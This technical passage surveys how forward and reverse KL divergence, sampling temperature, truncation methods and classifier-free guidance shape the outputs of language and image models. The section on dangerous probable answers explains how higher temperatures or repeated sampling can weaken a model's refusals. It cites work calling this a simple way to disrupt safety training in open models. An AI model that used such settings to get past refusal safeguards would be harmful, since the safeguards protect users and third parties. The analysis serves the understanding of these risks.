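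Nobody knows the entropy of human text, but the right-hand side also equals the training loss, which is easy to measure. Zucchet and Linderman compared loss and entropy in OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The two matched closely at every size, after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, when each model was tested on the data it had last trained on. A second family, Pythia, gave the same result. They infer that pretrained models err by leaking probability outside the data rather than by being overconfident about common tokens.

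This is good evidence about the direction of the error in models people use. It doesn't measure the size of the leak, which would require knowing the entropy of the text itself, and it doesn't distinguish harmless rewordings from dangerous inventions. Larger models have a lower loss and a lower entropy, so scale appears to reduce the problem. Forward KL makes a model more varied than its reference, but not necessarily more varied than it was before. Fine-tuning, for example, lowered entropy despite using forward KL, because the fine-tuning examples were less varied.

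Reverse KL has no equally simple rule. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small model to reproduce next-token distributions for many contexts at once. With few contexts, the model ended up close to its reference under either loss. With more, reverse KL made it less varied than the reference, as the label "mode-seeking" suggests. But when there were too many contexts to fit, or the reference was too spread out, reverse KL also made the model more varied. The reason is visible when one writes reverse KL as

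−Σ q(x) log p(x) − entropy of q

The first term favours outcomes that are common under the reference. When the reference is nearly flat, that term hardly varies between outcomes, and the second term pushes the model to spread out. Zucchet and Linderman saw no such reversal on average in their language-model experiments, though they expect it in some individual contexts.

### Distillation under each direction

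Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher. The teacher supplies probabilities for any text, so builders can use either forward or reverse KL. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, made an early case for reverse KL in language models. They argued that a small student cannot express everything its teacher does, so forward KL makes it give too much probability to text the teacher would almost never generate. They replaced forward with reverse KL and trained the student on its own samples.

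They tested students from 120 million to 7 billion parameters on following instructions. In one comparison, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model taught a 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 rated the answers, and each model's score was its total rating as a percentage of the reference answers' total. On a test of 500 instructions, the reverse-KL student scored 76.4, compared with 73.7 for standard distillation, 73.0 for fine-tuning without a teacher, and 79.0 for the teacher itself. The reverse-KL student therefore closed about half the gap between standard distillation and the teacher, although the training method had changed as well as the divergence.

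Gu and colleagues also had problems caused by relying on a reference model. Some students, especially small ones, learned to repeat phrases because the teacher gave repetitive text a high probability. The sum of log-ratios used in training also favoured short texts, and students began to return empty answers. The researchers reduced the repetition by drawing training samples from a mixture with 20% weight on the teacher, and they addressed the empty answers by adjusting for length. Reverse KL discourages only outputs to which the reference gives a low probability. If the reference wrongly gives a strange output a high probability, a student trained on its own samples can learn to produce it.

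Later work separated the effects of the two changes. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three sizes of Qwen3 teacher into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They tested each direction of KL on text from the student and on text from the teacher. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with both sources of text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. So the loss of variety came from reverse KL, not from the student's samples. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

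Gu and colleagues reported a negligible loss of diversity, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained with reverse KL are often more confident than their teachers. It attributes this to the terms for all the other tokens, which consistently push up the target token's score even when this doesn't improve the match with the teacher. However, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out that forward KL can make a student with limited capacity spread its probability too widely.

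*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) presents Jensen–Shannon divergence as a compromise between forward and reverse KL, particularly when the teacher is uncertain and reverse KL might concentrate the student on too few of the teacher's answers. Calculating the divergence over every possible token takes a lot of compute, so builders often include only the most probable ones. Zucchet and Linderman found that this shortcut can also change the student's entropy, depending on whether the teacher or the student selects the tokens and how the remaining probability is handled.

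The compromise matters most in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra feedback about how to solve the task. That feedback makes the teacher's answers less varied. The student learns to copy them and then becomes the basis for the next teacher, so variety can keep shrinking. In tests on chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, reverse KL caused entropy to collapse, while an even mixture of forward and reverse KL kept it stable. Updating the teacher slowly also helped. As long as entropy did not collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings.

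Developers may not know which loss they used. Zucchet and Linderman note that a self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues describes reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL.

### Alpha-divergences and mathematical proofs

Builders can also choose a point between forward and reverse KL by using an alpha-divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues define alpha so that 0 gives forward KL and 1 gives reverse KL. They used this kind of loss to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Their reference distribution was the original model's outputs, filtered to keep only correct proofs.

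In one of their small examples, the first and third of three possible answers are correct, so the reference gives the three answers probabilities of ½, 0 and ½. One generator gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Forward KL is lower for the first generator, at 0.42 against 0.57, even though it is wrong 34% of the time and the second only 10%. At an alpha of 0.99 the order reverses, with a divergence of 34.1 for the first generator and 10.3 for the second.

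Kruszewski and colleagues explain this by splitting the divergence into a penalty for the total probability of wrong answers and a measure of how well the generator preserves the proportions among correct ones. If a generator is right 90% of the time, the penalty is about 0.1 under forward KL and about 10 at an alpha of 0.99, and it grows without limit as alpha approaches 1. Training with alpha near 1 therefore mainly maximizes how often answers are correct and does little to preserve the proportions among them.

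They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | Single attempt | Within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpha 0, forward KL | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Alpha 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Alpha 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Alpha 0.999, almost reverse KL | 71.7% | 81.5% |
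| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |

Raising alpha from 0.25 to 0.999 made the model much more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it solved 14 fewer of the 200 problems within 256 attempts. Its proofs also used a narrower range of known theorems. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO and no penalty produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

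The differences between neighbouring values of alpha are less certain. Results for 0.96 and 0.97 differed by nine problems, which is probably noise in a test of this size. Kruszewski and colleagues also had to cap the training signal to keep training stable at low values of alpha, so those runs did not follow the forward-KL gradient exactly. They leave open how much the results reflect different optima and how much they reflect different paths through training. The penalised version of GRPO reached nearly the same balance as an alpha of 0.25, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that choosing the direction of the KL divergence is not the only way to preserve variety.

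Lean makes variety unusually safe. Its checker rejects every wrong proof, so a model can make 255 bad attempts and still be useful if one succeeds. A chatbot usually gives a single answer without such a check, so the 38% of failures at an alpha of 0.25 would matter more than the extra problems solved. In their ethics statement, Kruszewski and colleagues consider a model that fails the checker more often to be a small risk in theorem proving, but a greater concern if people use the method to make models follow rules of behaviour.

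### Preference training for image generators

Research on image generators has produced evidence for both directions. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned diffusion models on 851,293 pairs of images in which people had preferred one to the other. Their method, DMPO, minimises reverse KL to an ideal distribution that favours preferred images. They compared it with Diffusion-DPO, an earlier method which they show approximately minimises forward KL. The two objectives have the same optimum, so Li and colleagues attribute the expected difference in results to the limited flexibility of real networks.

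DMPO did better on most automatic ratings and in a user study with 100 prompts. One of the automatic ratings was ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. The table shows average ImageReward scores for three generations of Stable Diffusion on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that also supplied the training pairs.

| Original model | Before preference training | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO |
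|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The advantage of reverse KL shrinks from 0.47 to 0.10 and then to 0.02 as the original model improves. This fits the objection about flexible models, although the training settings also differed between the models. The direction looks even less important when compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images, which is closer to forward KL. Fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score to 0.50, most of the way to DMPO's, so forward KL alone cannot explain Diffusion-DPO's weak result on that model.

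In *FlowCPO*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with forward KL. Their method trains one branch of the model on preferred images and a mirrored branch on rejected ones. Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they compared it with FlowDPO, which extends DPO to a related kind of generator. When the training images came from that same model, FlowCPO scored 0.84 against FlowDPO's 0.81 on a test of composing several objects, and 0.87 against 0.74 on a test of writing legible text in images. With training images from other models the results were mixed, and simple fine-tuning on the preferred images did better on several ratings.

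FlowDPO and FlowCPO also differ in the form of their losses, as well as in direction. FlowDPO's simplified loss subtracts the error on rejected images, so it can keep falling as that error grows. FlowCPO's loss adds two errors that can never be negative, so it cannot fall below zero. When Han and colleagues gave their general loss a strong negative weight on rejected images, the quality ratings fell sharply.

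The two teams disagree about which KL direction DPO represents. Li and colleagues classify Diffusion-DPO as forward KL and propose reverse KL as an improvement, while Han and colleagues classify FlowDPO as implicitly reverse KL and propose forward KL. Both descriptions have a basis, because DPO starts from an objective with a reverse-KL penalty but its loss averages over a fixed set of images, as forward KL does. To predict what a training method will do, a builder has to check which samples the loss averages over and how it treats rejected examples, as well as the name of the divergence.

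## Choosing how to sample: temperature and truncation

Maximum likelihood training leaves some of a language model's probability on text nobody would write. A developer can reduce that probability without retraining by adjusting the next-token probabilities before sampling each token. In this setting, the trained model's distribution is the reference p, and the adjusted distribution is q.

Suppose a model continues "The soup was" with "hot" at probability 0.6, "cold" at 0.3, "salty" at 0.09 and "asleep" at 0.01. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1:

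q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36, 0.09, 0.0081 and 0.0001. Dividing by their sum leaves "asleep" at about 0.02%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots and raises "asleep" to about 5.8%. As the temperature falls toward zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, but no temperature above zero removes a word completely.

Truncation does remove words. It deletes some candidates and rescales the rest, and the common methods differ in which words they keep:

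- Top-k keeps the k most probable words.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds words in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold. (The "p" in the name is this threshold, not the reference distribution.)
- Min-p keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's.
- Locally typical sampling ranks words by how close their negative log-probability is to the entropy of the whole distribution, then adds them in that order until their total reaches a threshold.

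| Rule | hot | cold | salty | asleep | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78.6% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.099 | 0.150 |
| Temperature 2 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 17.4% | 5.8% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Top-k with k = 3, or min-p at 0.1 | 60.6% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 0 | 0.010 | infinite |
| Top-p at 0.9, or locally typical at 0.9 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

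Locally typical sampling can remove the most probable word. The entropy here is 0.93, and the negative log-probabilities of "hot" and "cold" are 0.51 and 1.20. "Cold" ranks first because its value is closer to the entropy. With a threshold of 0.2, "cold" would be the only word left.

Builders often combine temperature with truncation, and the order affects which words can be sampled. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, min-p at 0.1 keeps all four words, because "asleep" now has more than a tenth of the probability of "hot". If min-p is applied first, it removes "asleep" before the temperature can raise its probability. Aboulalaâ writes that the convention is to apply temperature first, and that top-p is the default truncation method in deployed chat systems.

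### Small tails in long texts

Even a 1% chance of a bad word at each step makes at least one bad word likely in a long text. If the chance is the same at each of 200 steps, about 87% of texts contain at least one, since 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance per step to 0.02%, which lowers the share of texts with a bad word to about 4%.

One bad word can also spoil the text after it, because the model uses that word to predict the ones that follow. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) demonstrates this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, modified to have a small probability of drawing any word at random. Once a random word appeared, the model had to predict from a context that was not in its training data, and the text turned to nonsense.

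In a real model, the tail is usually spread over many words. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p, attributed the incoherence of plain sampling to tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but collectively too common. It argued that top-k handles this tail poorly because the number of sensible next words varies. There may be only one after "The capital of France is", while a story's opening may allow hundreds. A fixed k lets in bad words in the first case or excludes good ones in the second.

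### What truncation costs in KL

Suppose truncation keeps a set of words whose total probability under the model p is Z. The truncated distribution q multiplies the probability of each kept word by 1/Z, so log(q/p) is log(1/Z) for each of them. The reverse KL is therefore also log(1/Z), or 0.105 for Z = 0.9. The forward KL is infinite, as with any truncation.

Top-k and top-p sampling keep only some of the model's candidate words and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. No other distribution limited to the same words has a lower reverse KL from the model's original distribution. Top-k therefore gives the lowest reverse KL possible with k words. Top-p keeps the fewest words needed to keep the reverse KL at that step at or below the log of 1 over its threshold.

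The table also shows that the reverse KL reveals little about rare words. Top-p at 0.9 removes "asleep" and a temperature of 2 makes it nearly six times as likely, yet both have a reverse KL of about 0.105. The largest density ratio separates them better, at 1.11 for top-p and 5.8 for the temperature of 2.

Temperature has a reading of its own in terms of reverse KL. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, showed that temperature sampling chooses the q that maximises

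(average of log p(x) over samples from q) + T × (entropy of q)

At T = 1 this expression is reverse KL with its sign changed, so the best q is the model itself. A lower temperature gives less weight to entropy and concentrates q on the most probable words. At T = 0 only the first term remains, which gives greedy decoding. Top-k and top-p solve the same problem but limit which words q may use.

*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out that adding only a reverse-KL penalty towards the model amounts to temperature scaling on the kept words. If the score is the log-probability and the penalty has weight λ, the temperature is λ/(1 + λ), so a weight of 1 gives a temperature of 0.5.

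The penalty does change the result when it is combined with another goal. Ji and colleagues added a reward for covering good alternatives when a system draws several samples. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model at a temperature of 0.9, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.0% to 71.6%, while top-k reached 56.2%.

In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested whether these divergences track text quality. They describe truncation as trading recall (the ability to produce everything people write) for precision (the share of outputs that are good). A reader notices one terrible output, but probably won't notice that a sentence is missing if the model can say the same thing another way.

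They applied five sampling methods to three small models from the GPT-2 era and used a larger model, GPT-J, as the reference. They measured how close the generated text was to human writing with an automatic score, MAUVE, and used no human judges. Settings with a lower reverse KL to GPT-J tended to score better. Rank correlations with MAUVE ranged from −0.73 to −0.80 for reverse KL and from −0.33 to −0.49 for forward KL, which was smoothed to keep it finite. Moderate truncation produced the best text. When the researchers used the human test text as the reference instead, forward KL had the stronger correlation for all three models, so the result depends partly on the choice of reference.

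### Truncation as a repair

If training spread probability too widely, truncation may bring the model closer to real language. Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture:

model = λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution)

The second part keeps the loss finite when an unexpected word appears. Truncation should remove what this part added and keep every word people might really use.

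This gives a way to judge truncation rules. If 20% of the probability is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word receives only 0.0004% from the spreading. So if the model gives a word 1%, most of that must come from the true distribution. On this view, even "asleep" is a legitimate continuation, perhaps from a children's story, and top-p should not delete it.

Hewitt and colleagues found similar cases in practice. After "Donald", the large version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 deletes every other continuation. Their alternative, eta-sampling, deletes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the model's predictions become more spread out. Human judges found its long documents more plausible than those from earlier methods. The researchers base the second threshold on the assumption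 that the model spreads less excess probability where many words are possible, and they call this their most tenuous assumption.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proved that deleting words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word has a nonzero true probability, meaning that a person might write it. The guarantee doesn't exclude falsehoods or threats, because people write those too.

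### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p for keeping text coherent at high temperatures. In one example, the model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cuts this to 34.4%. Top-p then raises it only to 38.2%, because it keeps many unlikely words whose probabilities have risen. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", which raises "light" to 80.9%.

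Their tests on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also show how quickly raising the temperature can make answers wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems that Mistral 7B, a small language model, answered correctly.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

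Min-p slows the decline, but the best result in the table is top-p at the lowest temperature. On GPQA, a harder science test, min-p scored 26.3% at a temperature of 2, while top-p scored 6.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so min-p did about as well as guessing.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better. The original human study had left out the scores for plain sampling, which were a third of those collected. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures, min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only one remained significant.

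They also ran a much larger test on GSM8K, with nine models in base and instruction-tuned versions, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation method. With equal tuning, min-p did about as well as the other methods. In a second run with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others for two of twelve models. In the original paper's tests with an AI judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p. That paper also reported the better of two scores for min-p and the worse of two for top-p.

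Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a new human study, which they say supports their claims. They defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues counter that, in the new study, min-p had an advantage only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. They accept that min-p may help at high temperatures. For a builder who can choose the temperature, the dispute suggests that lowering it matters more than choosing between top-p and min-p.

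### Searching for the most probable text

Research on older models showed that the most probable text is not necessarily the best, even if lowering the temperature helps. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable German translation, under a neural translation model, for each of 2,169 English sentences. Their program could not check every possible translation, but adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so the program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

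The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds that translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Ordinary beam search scored 30.3 because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long texts tend to be less probable than short ones. If a good translation has 40 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 6 in 10 million. An empty translation needs only the token that ends the text, so it is more probable than the good translation if the model gives that token a probability of one in a million. An exact search for the most probable translation would then always return the empty one, even though a sampler would almost never produce it.

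Requiring a minimum length didn't solve the problem, because many translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each log-probability by the text's length made exact search nearly as good as beam search.

Open-ended writing fails in another way. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue an article about unicorns found in the Andes. Beam search that kept 32 partial texts at each step repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and with 64 or more it stopped immediately. They found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable.

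Generative adversarial networks for images have a gentler counterpart, the truncation trick, which redraws any random number in the latent that is too far from zero. With 512 numbers and a cut-off of 0.5, latents lie about 6.4 from the centre instead of the usual 22.6. The images usually look more typical but vary less, and some generators produce visual flaws because such latents were rare in training. Unlike exact search with text, the trick narrows the range of latents without searching for an extreme output. As the cut-off approaches zero, the latent approaches all zeros, which gave an ordinary face in the StyleGAN2-ADA experiment described earlier.

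### When the probable answer is the dangerous one

Temperature also affects whether a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.99 and a harmful answer with probability 0.01, and the first token determines which one it gives. A temperature of 2 raises the chance of the harmful answer to 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.01%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that higher temperatures weaken refusals that real models would give under greedy decoding, and describes changing the sampling settings as a simple way to disrupt the safety training of open-source models.

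Even at an ordinary temperature, a user may get a harmful answer by asking repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) raises the same concern about borderline requests that a model refuses on some attempts and answers on others.

Lower temperatures and truncation help only when the safe answer is the more probable one. If the harmful answer begins with probability 0.95 and the refusal with 0.05, top-p at 0.9 removes the refusal. A popular misconception can also be more probable than the truth, and a lower temperature then makes the model repeat it more consistently. Aboulalaâ notes more generally that a high-probability answer is typical but not necessarily correct.

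Sharpening each token is also different from sharpening whole texts. Suppose a reply begins with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A there is only one possible ending, and after B there are ten equally likely ones. Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.5 still produces A half the time. Sampling whole replies at that temperature would produce A 91% of the time, because the reply beginning with A is ten times as probable as each reply beginning with B.

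Truncation has the same limitation. A sentence that pairs a medicine with the wrong schedule may contain only common words, so a rule that checks one token at a time will let it through. The rule can also make such a sentence more likely. If truncation keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each of 200 steps, every text that survives becomes (1/0.9)^200, or about 1.4 billion, times as likely as before, whether harmless or dangerous. The reverse KL is only 0.105 at each step but 21 for whole texts.

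## Steering towards a class: what guidance does

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and teaching a network to estimate the original. That estimate can be used to calculate the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image raises its log-probability fastest. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and follows the score in small steps while the noise level falls. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, and others are deterministic.

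Guidance steers this process towards a class or prompt z. In the usual version, classifier-free guidance, the network supplies one direction for images of the class and another for images in general. At each step the sampler follows

(1 + w) × (direction for the class) − w × (direction for all images)

Setting w to −1 ignores the class, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary sampling from the class. Positive values exaggerate the difference that the class makes. Many developers quote 1 + w instead of w.

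### The distribution guidance is meant to produce

According to the usual belief, guidance samples from a tilted distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(z|x)^(1+w)

where p(z|x) is the probability that image x belongs to the class. By Bayes' rule this is the class distribution p(x|z) multiplied by p(z|x)^w, so a larger w favours images that belong to the class more certainly.

This target has an exact meaning in terms of reverse KL. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, show that no other distribution gains as much average log p(z|x) for the same reverse KL from the class distribution. Equivalently, the tilted distribution maximises

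(average of log p(z|x) over samples from q) − (1/w) × KL(q‖p(·|z))

This is a score with a drift penalty whose weight is 1/w. Raising w from 1 to 10 cuts the penalty to a tenth.

Guidance doesn't sample from this distribution. The formula for the combined direction is correct for images without noise, but the sampler works on noisy ones. There it would need the direction for a distribution that was tilted first and then had noise added. Guidance combines two distributions that already contain noise, and tilting after adding noise generally gives a different distribution.

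Suppose one class is spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to 2 and the other over −2 to −1. Without noise, points at 1 and 2 are equally certain to belong to the first class. After noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added, a point observed at 1 has a 68% chance of coming from the first class, a point at 2 has an 81% chance, and a point at 4 has a 95% chance. The probability of the first class now rises with distance from the other class, so guidance pushes samples in that direction. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for models that fill in hidden tokens instead of removing noise, with samples deviating from the tilted distribution at every positive w.

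### Samples at the edge of a class

In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) worked out where the samples go. Their main example, like the one above, has two classes that don't overlap. Every member of the class has p(z|x) = 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the intended distribution is the same for every w above zero. Yet the samples gather at the edge of the class farthest from the other class.

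Their Theorem 1 puts the classes on the intervals from α₁ to α₂ and from −α₂ to −α₁, with densities that don't vary too much. If a deterministic sampler has exact directions and w is large enough, the sample falls between

α₂ (1 − C/√(ln w)) and α₂

with probability at least 1 − e^(−cw), where C and c are positive constants that depend on the classes. The proof follows a sample's path. While the sample is nearer the wrong class, guidance multiplies the push towards the right one by up to about 2w + 1. The sample shoots past the right class, and ordinary denoising then pulls it back. It reaches the far edge so late that it has no time to move further in.

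The theorem establishes the direction of the drift better than its size. Halving the gap to the edge requires raising w to the fourth power, and the formal version applies only if w exceeds 10^4,000. Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to find the smallest w that works. In a simulation with two square classes, the samples were already sharply concentrated at w = 3.

Theorem 2 covers two overlapping bell curves, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), with guidance towards the first. For large w, the sample is positive with probability at least 1 − e^(−cw²), and it exceeds √(w+1)/4 with probability at least 1 − e^(−cw), for suitable constants c. Bell curves extend without limit, so the samples keep moving outwards as w grows.

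The path in this case follows a short equation,

dx/ds = (1 + w) − w · tanh(s·x)

where s runs from 0 to 1 and x starts as a draw from N(0, 1). Solving it numerically shows what happens at ordinary values of w.

| w | Median of the intended distribution | Median under guidance | Share of the class beyond the guided median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10% |
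| 10 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.3% |

At w = 3 the samples are also less varied, with the middle 68% spanning 1.2 instead of 2. Applying a temperature of 0.35 to the class distribution would narrow it by the same amount but leave the median at 1. Guidance instead concentrates the samples around a value that only a tenth of the class exceeds. They are therefore less diverse without being more typical, which developers may not expect if they know guidance as a setting that lowers diversity, as truncation does.

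### Imperfect models and the support

The results so far assume exact directions, which no trained network has. In Theorem 3, Chidambaram and colleagues show that for any error level ε between 0 and 1, however small, there are two classes and a pair of estimated directions, each with an average squared error of at most ε, for which samples almost always land outside the support of the data when guidance is strong enough.

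In the construction, the estimates are exact up to the point R = ln(w)/32. Beyond R they are simply −x, for both the class and the data as a whole. The terms of the guided equation then cancel,

x − (1 + w)x + wx = 0

and a sample that overshoots past R stops there for good. The average error is tiny because noisy training images almost never fall beyond R. Forward KL, which also averages over the data, has the same weakness.

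According to the paper's abstract, this happens for any nonzero level of error, but the theorem shows only that some estimates with a small error fail. The example also needs R to lie beyond the class's edge at 2, which requires w above 6 × 10^27.

In *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, Luo, Yao and Li (2026) describe a more general way that guidance can make errors harmful. A learned direction can contain an error that moves probability around in loops, with as much entering each region as leaving it. This error does no harm in ordinary sampling, but guidance changes how the samples are distributed, so the flows no longer balance. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a class of bell-curve mixtures, these errors account for most of the KL divergence between sampling with learned directions and sampling with exact ones once w is large enough.

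In May 2026 a more reassuring theorem appeared. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, proved that guided samples converge to the support of the target class at any w of zero or more, from any starting point and in any number of dimensions. The result holds for deterministic samplers, and with probability 1 for those that add noise. It requires:

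- exact directions
- classes on separate, bounded, convex regions, each with some interior
- a target class whose density stays above some positive minimum throughout its region
- steps that are small enough, where the permitted size may shrink as w grows.

In simulations the samples also reached regions that were not convex, though the proof doesn't cover them.

The two papers are compatible. The samples in Theorem 1 also end up inside the support, at its edge. Theorem 3 drops the assumption that the directions are exact. Cao and colleagues note that their result still holds if the errors have a fixed upper limit everywhere, but the errors in Theorem 3 grow without limit as the noise vanishes. Cao and colleagues could not extend their proof to errors that are small only on average, because that average is taken over the distributions used in training, which guided samples do not follow.

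They conclude that implausible images under strong guidance come from estimation errors or coarse steps, not from guidance itself. In an example from *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024), three clusters lie in a row, and strong guidance towards the middle one can split it in two when the steps are coarse.

Staying within the support is a much weaker property than being typical, and Cao and colleagues do not establish where in the support the samples land. Suppose a class is spread evenly over an interval, and a sampler draws evenly from only the tenth farthest from the other class. It never leaves the support, and its reverse KL from the class is only log 10, about 2.3, but it misses nine tenths of the class. If the classes are overlapping bell curves, the support is the whole line, so a guarantee of staying inside it excludes nothing. The theorem therefore gives only limited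 support to the critic in the dispute over faces, who expected a model of realistic images to keep steered images plausible.

### What happens with real images

Chidambaram and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in image models, starting with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They treated one digit as the target and the other nine as the opposing class, and tracked the average position of the samples along the line between the two groups. At high w the samples overshot and came back, as in the theory. The best-looking digits came at about w = 3, the largest value they tried that produced no overshoot. The pattern was similar for all ten digits.

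It did not carry over to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where classes are harder to separate. Even at w = 24, pictures of tigers moved steadily outwards and never came back, which is closer to Theorem 2. The researchers therefore measured how far pixel values strayed outside the valid range of 0 to 255. For tigers and peacocks, the best pictures came at w = 4, the largest value tested with no such error. For killer whales and porcupines, w = 4 was already too high. The measure was little use for basketballs, because it did not rise steadily with w and the pictures were poor throughout.

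From this they suggest choosing the largest w at which samples approach the class without overshooting or, where the classes are not well separated, the largest w at which the finished samples stay within the support. These are rules of thumb, based on a few values of w and on the researchers' own judgement of the pictures. The pixel check is also a very loose test of support, since an image can have valid pixels and still look like nothing in the data.

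The theorems' one-dimensional setting may exaggerate the problem. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) studied two bell-curve clusters and found that overshoot was clear in 2 dimensions but practically absent in 200, even at w = 15. In high dimensions, a sample's class is determined early. After that, the direction for the class matches the direction for all images, so guidance adds nothing. The result assumes that the directions are exact and that the cluster centres move farther apart as dimensions are added. When the centres are closer together, guidance affects the sample for longer.

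Strong guidance can still make the output of current models less varied. Metzer and colleagues generated pictures of corgis in space with FLUX.2, a recent image model. Without extra guidance, the pictures varied widely. At w = 5.25, a recommended setting for that model, every picture showed a corgi in the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing even at w = 12, so the same setting can reduce variety much more for one prompt than for another.

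*Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) connects the outward push with a familiar flaw, garish colour. Many image models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, stronger guidance produced latents farther from zero, which decoded into more saturated pictures. The paper's theory predicts the push only for classes on the outside of the data, with no other class beyond them.

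Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They represent the data as a whole by a single bell curve and the class by several, because models make poor images without a prompt. In one example, the class has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, and the general model is N(0, 1). By their formula, w = 2 moves the peaks to about −8 and 8, far beyond almost every real member of the class. Guidance also draws samples towards the single image that the sampler would make from a starting noise of zero.

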